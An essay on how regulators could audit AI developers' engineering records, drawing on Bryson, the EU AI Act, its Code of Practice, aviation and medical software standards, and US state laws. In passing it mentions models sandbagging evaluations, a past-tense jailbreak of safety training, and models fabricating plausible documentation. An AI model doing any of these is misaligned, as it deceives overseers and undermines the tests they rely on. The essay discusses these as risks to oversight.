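# How regulators can examine the engineering practice of AI developers

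## The idea: inspect how AI is built, and hold its builders to account

A process audit examines how a company made a product and whether its staff followed the company's stated procedures. The examiner reads the developer's engineering record and compares it with accepted practice. The record consists of everything the developer keeps that shows who decided, built, tested or changed what, and when. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have worked this way for decades, usually while also testing the finished product. Applying the method to AI is a newer proposal, and it seems awkward at first because the most capable AI systems learn their behaviour from data and nobody can fully explain how they produce a given output.

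The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2019) argued that this is much less of an obstacle than it looks in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. In her account, machine learning automates part of the design work but leaves the designer in place. Someone still chooses the learning algorithm and the data, and decides when the system has trained enough for release, which test will detect that point, and whether testing continues if the system keeps learning in use. Developers have to make these decisions anyway, and the decisions "can easily be documented". An authority can therefore hold any maker of AI to account by asking for the documents.

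Bryson admits that developers do not always follow good practice, and she treats the lapse as the law would treat any other sloppy manufacturing. Expertise and precedent determine what counts as an adequate process. Before licensing a product, after a complaint, or during a routine inspection, an authority can check whether the developer followed and documented that process. Bryson adds that society "may require more regulatory bodies with expertise in examining the accounts of software development".

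The aim is to hold people responsible. Bryson argues that fines and prison terms do not matter to an AI system, so a law that held the system itself responsible would create "the ultimate shell company", a legal person set up to absorb blame. A court can use the record to work out which humans did what. Bryson also suggests that the law could treat a failure to provide for accountability as negligence, and needless obscurity as deliberate evasion. Under such a rule, developers would gain nothing by keeping poor records.

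### The comparison with a company audit

In the chapter, Bryson says she had heard respected AI professionals claim that a legal right to explanation would rule out many advanced machine learning techniques, because their exact workings are too complex to know. She answers that companies are opaque too. Auditors look for a paper trail, or perhaps witnesses, showing that people followed appropriate procedures, and never examine employees' synapses or gene regulation. Similarly, people can regulate cycling in traffic without understanding the physics of torque. Software even has an advantage over paper records, because the tools engineers use to build a system can also log each step and prompt them for their reasons.

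Bryson has since applied the argument to European law. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (2024), she wrote of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, that the EU could not possibly chase down every part of an AI business. It instead mandates business practices that it can inspect from time to time. Companies have to consider and address the risks of their own services, and the authorities "check the work". In October 2025 she spoke on the theme at GOTO Copenhagen, a conference of software developers. In the abstract for her talk, *AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy*, she wrote that far more complex human institutions function adequately although no individual understands them in every detail. According to *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, InfoQ's May 2026 report of the talk, she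 told the audience that both the Digital Services Act and the EU's AI Act provide for audits, and that nobody will audit each neuron of a network because "these are process audits". The examiner asks whether the developer followed best practice, what the tests were, and how the developer knew that the product was ready for release.

The comparison is good up to a point, but financial auditors do more than check procedure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Under its *AS 2301*, auditors who plan to rely on a company's controls, such as a rule that two people must approve every payment, test those controls. For significant risks, they should also carry out substantive procedures, even if the controls look sound. These include tests of details, such as pulling an invoice and checking that the money moved. The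 equivalent for AI would be to run the model and see what it does. Bryson does not object to this, and notes that anyone with access can treat a finished system as a black box and measure how its outputs vary with its inputs.

Another difference is that the trained network is the company's product, whereas an employee's brain is not. Company procedures also work partly because employees know the rules and want to avoid the penalties, and by Bryson's own account penalties mean nothing to a machine. An AI company's procedures bind its engineers and affect the model only through what the engineers do to it.

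### How developers build software, and what a model adds

Conventional software development follows a fairly settled series of steps. The team writes down what the software must do and for whom, then turns these requirements into a design and the design into code. A version control system records every change to the code with its author, date and stated reason, so anyone can later reconstruct the program exactly as it was on a given day. Colleagues review changes before they go in. Testers check the program's behaviour against the requirements, and a manager approves the release. The team then monitors the software in use, fixes faults and starts the cycle again.

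The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has built its oversight of medical device software on this cycle. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* distinguishes verification, which checks whether the output of a development phase meets the requirements for that phase, from validation, which checks whether the software as specified meets its users' needs and its intended use. Developers can verify software through code inspections, walkthroughs and design reviews as well as testing, and a formal design review includes people from outside the development team. The FDA acknowledges that both checks are difficult, because testing has to stop at some point and developers can rarely be sure that they have gathered sufficient evidence. Developers build up a level of confidence in the software, and they need more confidence when the hazard is greater.

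Recall data in the same guidance show why regulators care so much about records of change. The FDA analysed 3,140 recalls of medical devices between 1992 and 1998 and traced 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of these, or 79%, the developer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first production and distribution. A test of the original product could not have caught these defects. The FDA believes better procedures would have caught them, and calls validation and good engineering practice a principal means of avoiding them, but the recall data do not prove that better procedures would have worked.

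Training a model adds several steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, divide the work into six stages, which overlap in practice:

1. Data collection and curation. Developers gather text, images and other material, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content.
2. Pre-training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. The outcome is a "base model" with broad knowledge.
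3. Post-training. Developers fine-tune the base model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.
4. System integration. Engineers combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests.
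5. Deployment, either inside the company or to customers and the public.
6. Monitoring and updates after release.

Evaluations accompany these stages. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping with a cyberattack. Safety evaluations test how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold.

Much of what AI developers build is still ordinary software. People write the code that filters the data, runs the training and blocks harmful requests, and an examiner can follow it as they would any other code. But no one writes the model's weights, so an examiner cannot follow them in the same way. If an infusion pump must sound an alarm when air enters the line, an examiner can trace that requirement to a passage in the design, to particular lines of code and to a test, and back again. If a model must refuse to help with a biological weapon, the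 examiner can trace the requirement to the decision to filter certain data, to the examples of refusal used in post-training, and to an evaluation, but no line of code contains the refusal. Training turns the examples into behaviour through a statistical process, and the developer discovers the result by testing.

### Process audits and product tests

A product test examines what the finished product does, regardless of how its maker built it. In the weapons example, a tester would put thousands of requests to the model, some of them disguised, and count how many drew a useful answer. In a process audit, an examiner would ask who chose the test questions, whether the team set the pass mark before or after seeing the results, what happened to the runs that went badly, and whether the company released the same version it tested.

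Outsiders cannot see some of these matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. It adds that companies also use models internally, so a model can cause harm before any outsider has a product to test. The paper argues that even rigorous tests of a model are not enough, because risk arises from how digital systems, computing hardware and company governance interact. Many of its writers work for organisations that assess AI companies, and the paper openly advocates more such work, but that interest does not undermine its observation about hidden test conditions.

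Product tests, in turn, reveal things that nobody wrote down. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, report research showing that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training. An examiner reading the developer's files would probably not have found that. Brundage and colleagues accordingly define an audit broadly, as an examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims. It includes verifying particular statements, such as how much computing power was used in training, and evaluating systems and practices against a standard.

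### What the idea depends on

Whether regulators could examine AI developers in this way depends on whether they can examine the record, who is able to do it, and whether a good record shows that the product is safe.

Bryson is surely right that keeping a record is technically easy, but she concedes that not every system keeps one and that digital records are easy to delete or obscure. Ledgers, too, had to be made fit for inspection. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, for whom an audit is "an active process of making things auditable". Even where a record exists, outsiders may never see it. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal evaluations, but Bengio and colleagues find that much of this is undisclosed, partly for legitimate reasons such as trade secrets and security.

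Finding people who can assess the record is at least as hard. Bryson's regulatory bodies would need people who can tell a sound evaluation from a weak one. Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors so as not to rely entirely on governments for this expertise, but they warn that auditing could be reduced to a "checkbox exercise".

The main doubt is that, if a model learns its behaviour, a well-run development process may reveal little about what the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to take this doubt seriously. The mathematical objective used in training captures only part of what developers intend, developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge, and methods for explaining a model's internal workings remain unreliable. One study they describe found that language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points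 more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A company could have planned and reviewed that fine-tuning, run the usual benchmarks, filed the results and still released a worse product.

Bryson wrote before ChatGPT, but her argument contains a reply. The law already handles uncertain outcomes in medicine by using statistics on how often a treatment works, and it could do the same for a model whose behaviour varies. But those statistics have to come from tests, whose reliability is in doubt. Models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed during evaluations. This weakens product tests directly, and it also weakens process audits, because a developer asked how it knew a model was ready for release will usually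 cite a test result.

A bad record seems easier to interpret than a good one. If a developer cannot establish which version of a model it tested, its test results are of little use, regardless of how the model behaves. Decades of recalls, accidents and inspection reports from older regulated industries could help show how much a good record is worth.

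## The record a developer must keep

Engineers building a large AI model keep many records, mostly for their own work. They keep code in version control and use experiment trackers, programs that save the settings and results of each training run. They also debate decisions in email and chat. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that the technical tools often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. It proposes an "audit trail" that combines technical and managerial records in date order and makes any alteration detectable.

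### What each stage leaves behind

Early in development, the developer writes down the harms it thinks the model could cause. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories list the risks, write scenarios for each, and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be. An examiner can learn from these records whether the developer considered a particular harm. The date matters too, because a risk assessment written the week before release cannot have guided the choice of tests.

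Data records should give the source of each part of the training material, how the developer collected it, what the licence allows and which filters it passed through. If a company says that it removed instructions for making nerve agents, an examiner can look for the filter, its date and the resulting version of the dataset. The same records can show whether test questions got into the training data, in which case the model may have memorised the answers. Post-training needs separate records because people write or rate many of the examples. Ojewale and colleagues would keep the origin of that feedback and any reward models, which developers train to predict the ratings. They cite OLMo, an open model whose makers document its data, filters and training settings in detail. OLMo shows that developers can keep such records, although a project that publishes its work has fewer trade secrets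 to protect.

Version control records changes to the code, as in any software project. The changes that matter most to a model's safety may be small edits to the programs that filter data or score tests. The comments on a change show whether the reviewer asked any questions before approving it.

The configuration of a training run sets, among other things, the model's size, the mixture of data, and how far each mistake shifts the weights. Logs record the falling error rate, hardware failures, restarts, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. An examiner could use these records to determine which checkpoint became the product, whether engineers changed the configuration midway, and whether the computing power the company reported matches the machine time it used, though the records would not show what the model had learned.

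Evaluation records bear most directly on safety, and developers can easily leave results out of them. The plan should name the tests, the scoring rule and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. The results should contain the model's raw answers from every run, including those the team discarded. A team may discard a run for a good reason, such as a crashed server or a bug in the scoring program, but it may also run a test ten times with slightly different instructions and report only the run that looks best. A reader of the final table cannot tell which happened. Signatories to the Code commit to reporting all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. They also commit to providing at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for them. Five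 samples are far too few to check a score, though they show what a test looks like.

The record should name the person who decided that the evidence was good enough for release, and give the date, the evidence they had, and any conditions or waivers. Signatories to the Code also state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold, so an examiner can later check whether those conditions have arisen.

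After release, the developer logs changes and incidents. Ojewale and colleagues show why these logs are needed with an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings were active, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many companies, they write, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. Signatories to the Code acknowledge that it may be gone by the time they notice a serious incident. They commit to recording the chain of events, the inputs and outputs involved and the root cause, and to keeping the records for at least five years.

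### Following one risk through the record

A company could keep all of these records and still be unable to say which test justified a release. The records would lack traceability, the ability to follow one requirement or risk through design, code or training, test and release decision, and back. Joshua Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, treats accountability as the goal and traceability as a principle that engineers can put into practice. Traceability includes establishing both how a system worked and "how it was created and for what purpose". Kroll drew a set of software requirements from AI principles and policy documents from around the world, then matched them with the tools available to meet them. He found gaps between what traceability requires and what practitioners have.

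Suppose a developer fears that its new model could help an unskilled person break into a company's network. The Code provides for every step in the hypothetical example below.

| Link | Entry in the engineering record | Measure in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 3 February: the team adds "unskilled user breaks into a company network" to its risk list | 2.1 |
| Test | 10 February: the plan has the model attack a simulated network 200 times without human help | 3.2 |
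| Threshold | 10 February: the company will release the model only if fewer than 15% of attempts succeed | 4.1 |
| Raw result | 2 April: logs of 200 attempts by checkpoint 41, of which 22 succeed (11%) | 7.3 |
| Release decision | 9 April: the chief risk officer approves release, citing the result of 2 April | 7.2 and 8.1 |
| Monitoring | From 20 April: staff review suspicious hacking requests every week | 3.5 |

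An examiner can start with the risk and trace what the company did about it, or start with an attack in June and work back to the person who accepted the risk. Either way, the raw result matters more than the summary. Suppose the examiner finds in the logs that the simulated network crashed in 60 of the 200 attempts before the model could finish, and that the team counted those as failures by the model. Excluding the crashes, the model succeeded in 22 of 140 attempts, or 15.7%, which is over the threshold. Engineers could reasonably disagree about how to count the crashes, but an examiner can raise the question only if the developer kept the logs.

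The chain often breaks between the model that the company tested and the one it released. In the example, engineers might give the model another week of post-training after 2 April, or connect it to a web browser, and the test result would then describe a different product. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) reports a real case at a company whose release software would block an AI system that failed its tests. In all fourteen test records for one build, the field that should have identified the tested system was empty, and the only other identifier was the same for two different releases. The company's own checks missed the fault, but an outside tool found it, and the company fixed it within the week.

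Azarang read the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to deliver software or run AI models and agents, looking for a fingerprint of the whole system. This is a code computed from the model version, its instructions, its tools and its settings, and it changes whenever any of them does. None of the platforms records one by default. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 assign version numbers, but they refer to versions through labels that staff can move to a different version. The survey is one researcher's reading of public documentation, and the leading laboratories may have better systems of their own. Still, a developer that relies on the default settings will probably not have a fingerprint of its system.

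Approval can also be disconnected from the evidence. If the chief risk officer had signed on 1 April, both the signature and the test would be genuine, but the test would have played no part in the decision. Azarang considers a release justified only if the test came before the approval, and found no existing framework that checks this. After release, a report of misuse may reach the company as an ordinary customer complaint, with nothing to connect it to the risk list from February.

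### What EU law requires developers to write down

The AI Act has one set of documentation duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers, and another for general-purpose models.

For high-risk systems, Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which cover most of the stages above:

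- the steps of development, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and any trade-offs made to comply with the Act
- the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data
- the computing resources used
- the testing procedures and metrics, with test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons"
- the risk management system, relevant changes over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it on the market.

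The signature requirement helps an examiner because it attaches a name to each result. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and record-keeping, and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation and quality management papers available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

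The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation of a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and curation of the data, the computing power used in training, and energy consumption. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also include the evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, a detailed description of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 requires providers of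 these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

The Code adds detail for developers that sign it. Its Transparency chapter commits them to keeping earlier versions of the model documentation for ten years and protecting the documentation from "unintended alterations". That wording covers accidental changes, but Ojewale and colleagues want a record that would also expose deliberate ones.

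### What the lists leave out

Annex IV comes close to requiring a record of rejected designs, but a provider can explain the design it chose without mentioning those it rejected. An examiner would want to know if engineers had proposed a stricter data filter and managers had rejected it because it would delay the launch.

None of the lists requires a record of internal dissent. The Code treats open challenges to decisions as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but it does not commit signatories to recording them. It does commit signatories to reviewing their safety framework, the company's own rules for severe risks, at least once a year and recording any departures from it, with the reasons. A scientist's objection to a release that complied with the framework would not appear in that review.

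Failed experiments are the largest gap in the required record. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act (2026) shows. The exclusion cannot cover everything before launch, because the technical documentation must describe how the provider developed the product. But a model that a company abandons because it behaves dangerously never reaches the market, so it needs no technical documentation. If its successor has the same fault, records of the abandoned run could be the best evidence that the company knew about it.

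One reason to limit the record is that engineers who expect a regulator to read their objections may stop writing them down. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Others described colleagues becoming more serious about documentation. The respondents came from many industries and joined through an online survey platform, so the figures may not hold for AI laboratories, but the incentive to evade would be similar. Requiring developers to record only which options the group considered at each release decision, and who disagreed, would probably cause less evasion than demanding every email.

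### When AI agents write the code and the documents

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and this weakens the authorship history in version control, which used to be the most dependable part of the record. If an agent works through an engineer's account, version control may name that engineer as the author of code they have never read. One person may set the task and another approve the code, so an examiner needs to know who both were and which agent wrote it.

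*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes rules for banks and other regulated businesses, which remain responsible for their code even when an AI agent writes it. For the most sensitive code, such as the rules for granting credit, a person must approve the approach before the agent starts and authorise deployment afterwards. The company must record who reviewed the work, when they did so, what they changed and why they approved it. For other code that affects customers, the agent works alone until a person approves deployment. Low-risk internal code can go live without human review. In every case, the agent that wrote the code may not approve its deployment, and the company must keep a trace of how the agent generated the code, along with test results and security scans.

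Kang has not tried the scheme in a working company, and it would need changes for an AI laboratory. The program that scores a safety evaluation is internal code, so the scheme could easily put it in the category with no human reviewer, although an error there could put a dangerous model on the market. The ban on self-approval would also still let a second copy of the same model approve the first copy's work, and the two would probably miss the same errors. Human reviewers can also approve code without properly reviewing it. Kang suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they change anything, and an examiner could use the same figures to find approvals that were too fast to be real reviews, such as 3,000 lines of code approved in two minutes.

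The AI Act does not specify which agent logs to keep. Annex IV covers the use of pre-trained systems and tools from third parties, which does not fit a laboratory's own agent. Signatories to the Code describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but this gives much less information than a log would. A useful log would contain the task as the engineer set it, the version of the agent and its instructions, the files it opened, the commands it ran, the tests that failed, and each point where a person stepped in. The agent's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. Kang recommends storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, as do Ojewale and colleagues. This matters more when an agent has free access to the company's computers.

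Agents can also write the documentation. The Code allows signatories to keep evidence of their processes and key decisions in different places and compile it only when the AI Office asks. A company with poor records could have a model compile the evidence, and the model would fill the gaps with the dates and reasons a reader expects.

Language models can write plausible technical documentation for a system that does not exist, and other models can assess it, as Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) show in *AIReg-Bench*. They were testing whether language models can judge compliance with the AI Act, but hardly any real technical documentation under the Act is public. They therefore had gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three people with legal training read each excerpt and rated how plausible it was as a document that a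 large company might give its assessor. The median score was 4 out of 5. These readers were not engineers and were not asked to tell invented documents from real ones, but they had only the text to go on, as would an authority that reads only the technical documentation. Other models then judged whether the excerpts complied with the Act. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median compliance score on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts.

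People can falsify records without AI. One respondent to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues described staff making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reversing them after the audit. It is harder to make a false document agree with everything that machines recorded at the time. If a report describes 200 attempts on 2 April, storage that neither the staff nor their agents could edit should contain 200 log files from that day, a record of a matching amount of computing time and a fingerprint of the checkpoint.

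## The standard that practice is judged against

With good records, an examiner can check whether the developer in the hypothetical hacking example kept to its limit of 15% successful attacks. To judge whether 15% was low enough, or whether the developer should have run a different test, the examiner needs a standard from outside those records.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify such standards into three main types by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes the equipment or steps a firm must use. A performance-based rule sets the result and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it.

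American meat inspection has moved towards management-based regulation. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that was poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require meat and poultry plants to write their own safety plans. A plant draws a flow chart of its production, lists the hazards at each stage and identifies the "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce them. For each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, decides how often to check it, and writes down what staff will do if a batch falls outside it. Inspectors do not approve the plan in advance, but they can read it, check the records and take samples. The plant breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated meat.

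Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach can work well when firms differ and regulators find it hard to monitor results. AI seems to meet at least the second condition. The United States adopted management-based rules for chemical plants after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. A regulator can't reasonably wait for several such accidents to measure a firm's performance, and the same is true of the worst accidents AI might cause. The drawback is that people disagree about what good management is, so an examiner has to judge both the plan and whether the firm follows it.

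### The aviation standard

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, comes closest to prescribing how engineers should build software. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, completed it in 2011. Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, a company that uses DO-178C should meet every objective for its software's level and give the agency the supporting data on request. A company may use another method if it shows that the method is equally safe and obtains the agency's approval.

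Safety engineers set the level in a separate assessment of the aircraft, according to the worst thing that could happen if the software failed.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that struggles to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
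| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Independent verification means that someone other than the author checks the item and the company documents this separation. From Level C to Level A, the number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71, but the number that need an independent check rises from 5 to 30.

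In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind the objectives. At Level D, a company must show, among other things, that its software requirements comply with the system's requirements, and that the finished program meets the software requirements and handles abnormal inputs. Level C adds the detailed requirements from which programmers write the code, and checks of the code against those requirements.

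Some of the objectives are very exacting, especially those for test coverage. Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or a maintenance switch is on. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program, and here a single test in which the reversers deploy might be enough. At Level B, each decision must also come out both ways, so the testers need a second test in which the reversers stay shut. They could do this by leaving the lever alone, without ever trying the case of an aircraft in the air. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests:

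| Test | Wheels on the ground | Lever pulled | Switch on | Reversers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Deploy |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay shut |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Deploy |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the lever, and tests 3 and 4 only in the switch. A program that wrongly treated the wheels as always on the ground would pass tests 1 and 3 but fail test 2. If the records of a Level A program contain nothing like test 2, an examiner can make a finding without arguing about whether the testing was adequate in general.

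DO-178C requires a company to meet each objective and produce the evidence, but largely lets it choose how. It describes activities that would meet each objective, though Holloway and Graydon point out that a company may substitute its own if the authority agrees. The standard is therefore only partly a technology-based rule.

Most of the objectives concern correctness, meaning that the software does what its requirements specify. Correct software is safe only if its requirements cover everything needed for safety, and DO-178C relies on other processes to ensure that they do. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would not suit an industry whose software developers usually write their own requirements. AI developers do write their own requirements, and nobody has managed to write down everything a chatbot should and should not do. The study also found that the standard and its supporting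 documents rarely explain why meeting a given set of objectives is enough.

The coverage objectives have no obvious counterpart for a model's weights, because no programmer wrote the decisions that the weights encode. Other objectives would carry over easily. From Level D upwards, a company must label each version of each item, keep problem reports, control changes and be able to retrieve old versions. The company in the case Azarang reports, whose test records did not identify the system tested, would probably have failed even at Level D.

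### Medical devices, cars and industrial equipment

Other industries also vary the engineering work according to the danger. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, a program belongs to Class A if its failure could not injure anyone, Class B if it could cause a minor injury, and Class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Only Class C requires a detailed design for each unit of the software. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could avoid it. It lists design and testing methods and specifies how strongly each is recommended at each grade.

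IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four levels, each with a target failure rate. At the highest level, a system that runs continuously should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years. No company can test a program for that long, so for software the standard recommends development techniques for each level. The impossibility of such testing is probably the best practical argument for process standards, though it does not prove that the recommended techniques achieve the target.

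All of these standards depend on knowing how a product will be used. An engineer can work out what happens if a car's braking software fails, but a general-purpose AI model may write poems for one customer and help run a power station for another. Its developer therefore cannot assign it a level in the same way.

### Management and quality standards for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, covering subjects such as data quality and event logging. The organisation decides which controls it needs and explains why it left out the rest. An outside body can then certify the management system. The certificate provides some evidence that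 the organisation has procedures and uses them, but the standard does not specify how often a model may give dangerous advice, or which tests the organisation must run to find out.

The EU wanted something closer to the text of the AI Act, so the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on risk management, data, logging, accuracy, cybersecurity and other duties for high-risk systems. This work is still under way. The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, sets out how a provider can meet the quality management duties in Article 17 of the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers how an organisation manages its own AI objectives, whereas prEN 18286 covers whether a particular product meets the law's requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights.

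The draft went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025, which allowed national standards bodies to comment and vote on it. It was the first AI Act standard to reach this stage. A published standard gains its full legal effect only when the Commission lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the parts of the Act that it covers. The Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were progressing slowly.

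General-purpose models come under the Code of Practice instead. Its Safety and Security chapter is mostly management-based. Signatories write a safety framework, assess the risks of each model against it, and report the results to the AI Office. But the chapter dictates some of the framework's content. Signatories must consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, they define tiers by what a model can do, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

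The Code does not say where the tiers should lie. For evaluations, it commits signatories to methods that are at least "state of the art", so an examiner can compare a developer's methods with those of its peers. If most frontier developers test whether a model can hide its abilities during an evaluation, a developer that does not will have to explain why. The comparison works only if the examiner knows what other developers do, which is easier for an authority that receives reports from several companies than for an auditor who has seen only one. It also works badly if the whole industry overlooks the same problem.

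### Developers that write their own standard

American states have gone further in letting developers set their own standards. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it reviews those measures before release. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of the model's weights, the response to incidents and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must explain how it takes account of national and international standards, but it need not adopt any particular one. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of making a material change to the framework.

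New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), these developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports about their models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California gives developers 15 days to report such incidents.

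These laws let examiners make findings that were not possible before. If a company has published a promise to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and its records contain no such test for the latest one, that is a clear breach. A breach is much harder to show if the company promised only to test "where appropriate". The more precise and demanding a framework is, the easier it is to violate, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to make it vague. Publication creates some pressure against vagueness, because customers, journalists and rival companies can read the framework.

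A meat inspector can reject an inadequate plan and test the meat itself. SB 53 requires the framework to cover certain subjects but sets no minimum for how much risk the company must remove. New York may develop a stronger check, because a new state-backed research centre will help the office that enforces the Act review companies' frameworks. It is too early to know whether those reviews will lead companies to change anything.

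### Standards too vague to breach

The US government's main general guide to AI practice is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Under its four functions, an organisation should "govern" its AI work through policies and documentation, "map" the risks, "measure" them and "manage" them. The framework is voluntary, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

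*NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) argues that frameworks like NIST's cannot be used to show that a company fell short. Choi, a law professor, illustrates the problem with NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, which advises organisations to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. The detailed controls behind that advice refer to metrics, frequencies and response times that each organisation defines for itself. A company that fixes flaws within a day and one that takes a year could therefore both be following the framework. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework has the same weakness, because it advises programmers to follow all the secure coding practices that are "appropriate" to their languages and environment.

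Choi argues that adopting one of these frameworks usually means writing a justification for what the company already does. Even so, a 2018 Ohio law lets a business defend itself against a lawsuit over a data breach by showing that its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

Choi thinks NIST's advice is vague mainly because experts do not agree on how to write good software, and that another agency would have the same difficulty. The standard defence of loose frameworks is that fixed rules would freeze a fast-moving field. Choi thinks this explains only part of NIST's caution, because the agency has studied software standards for more than half a century and could have made its advice firmer by now.

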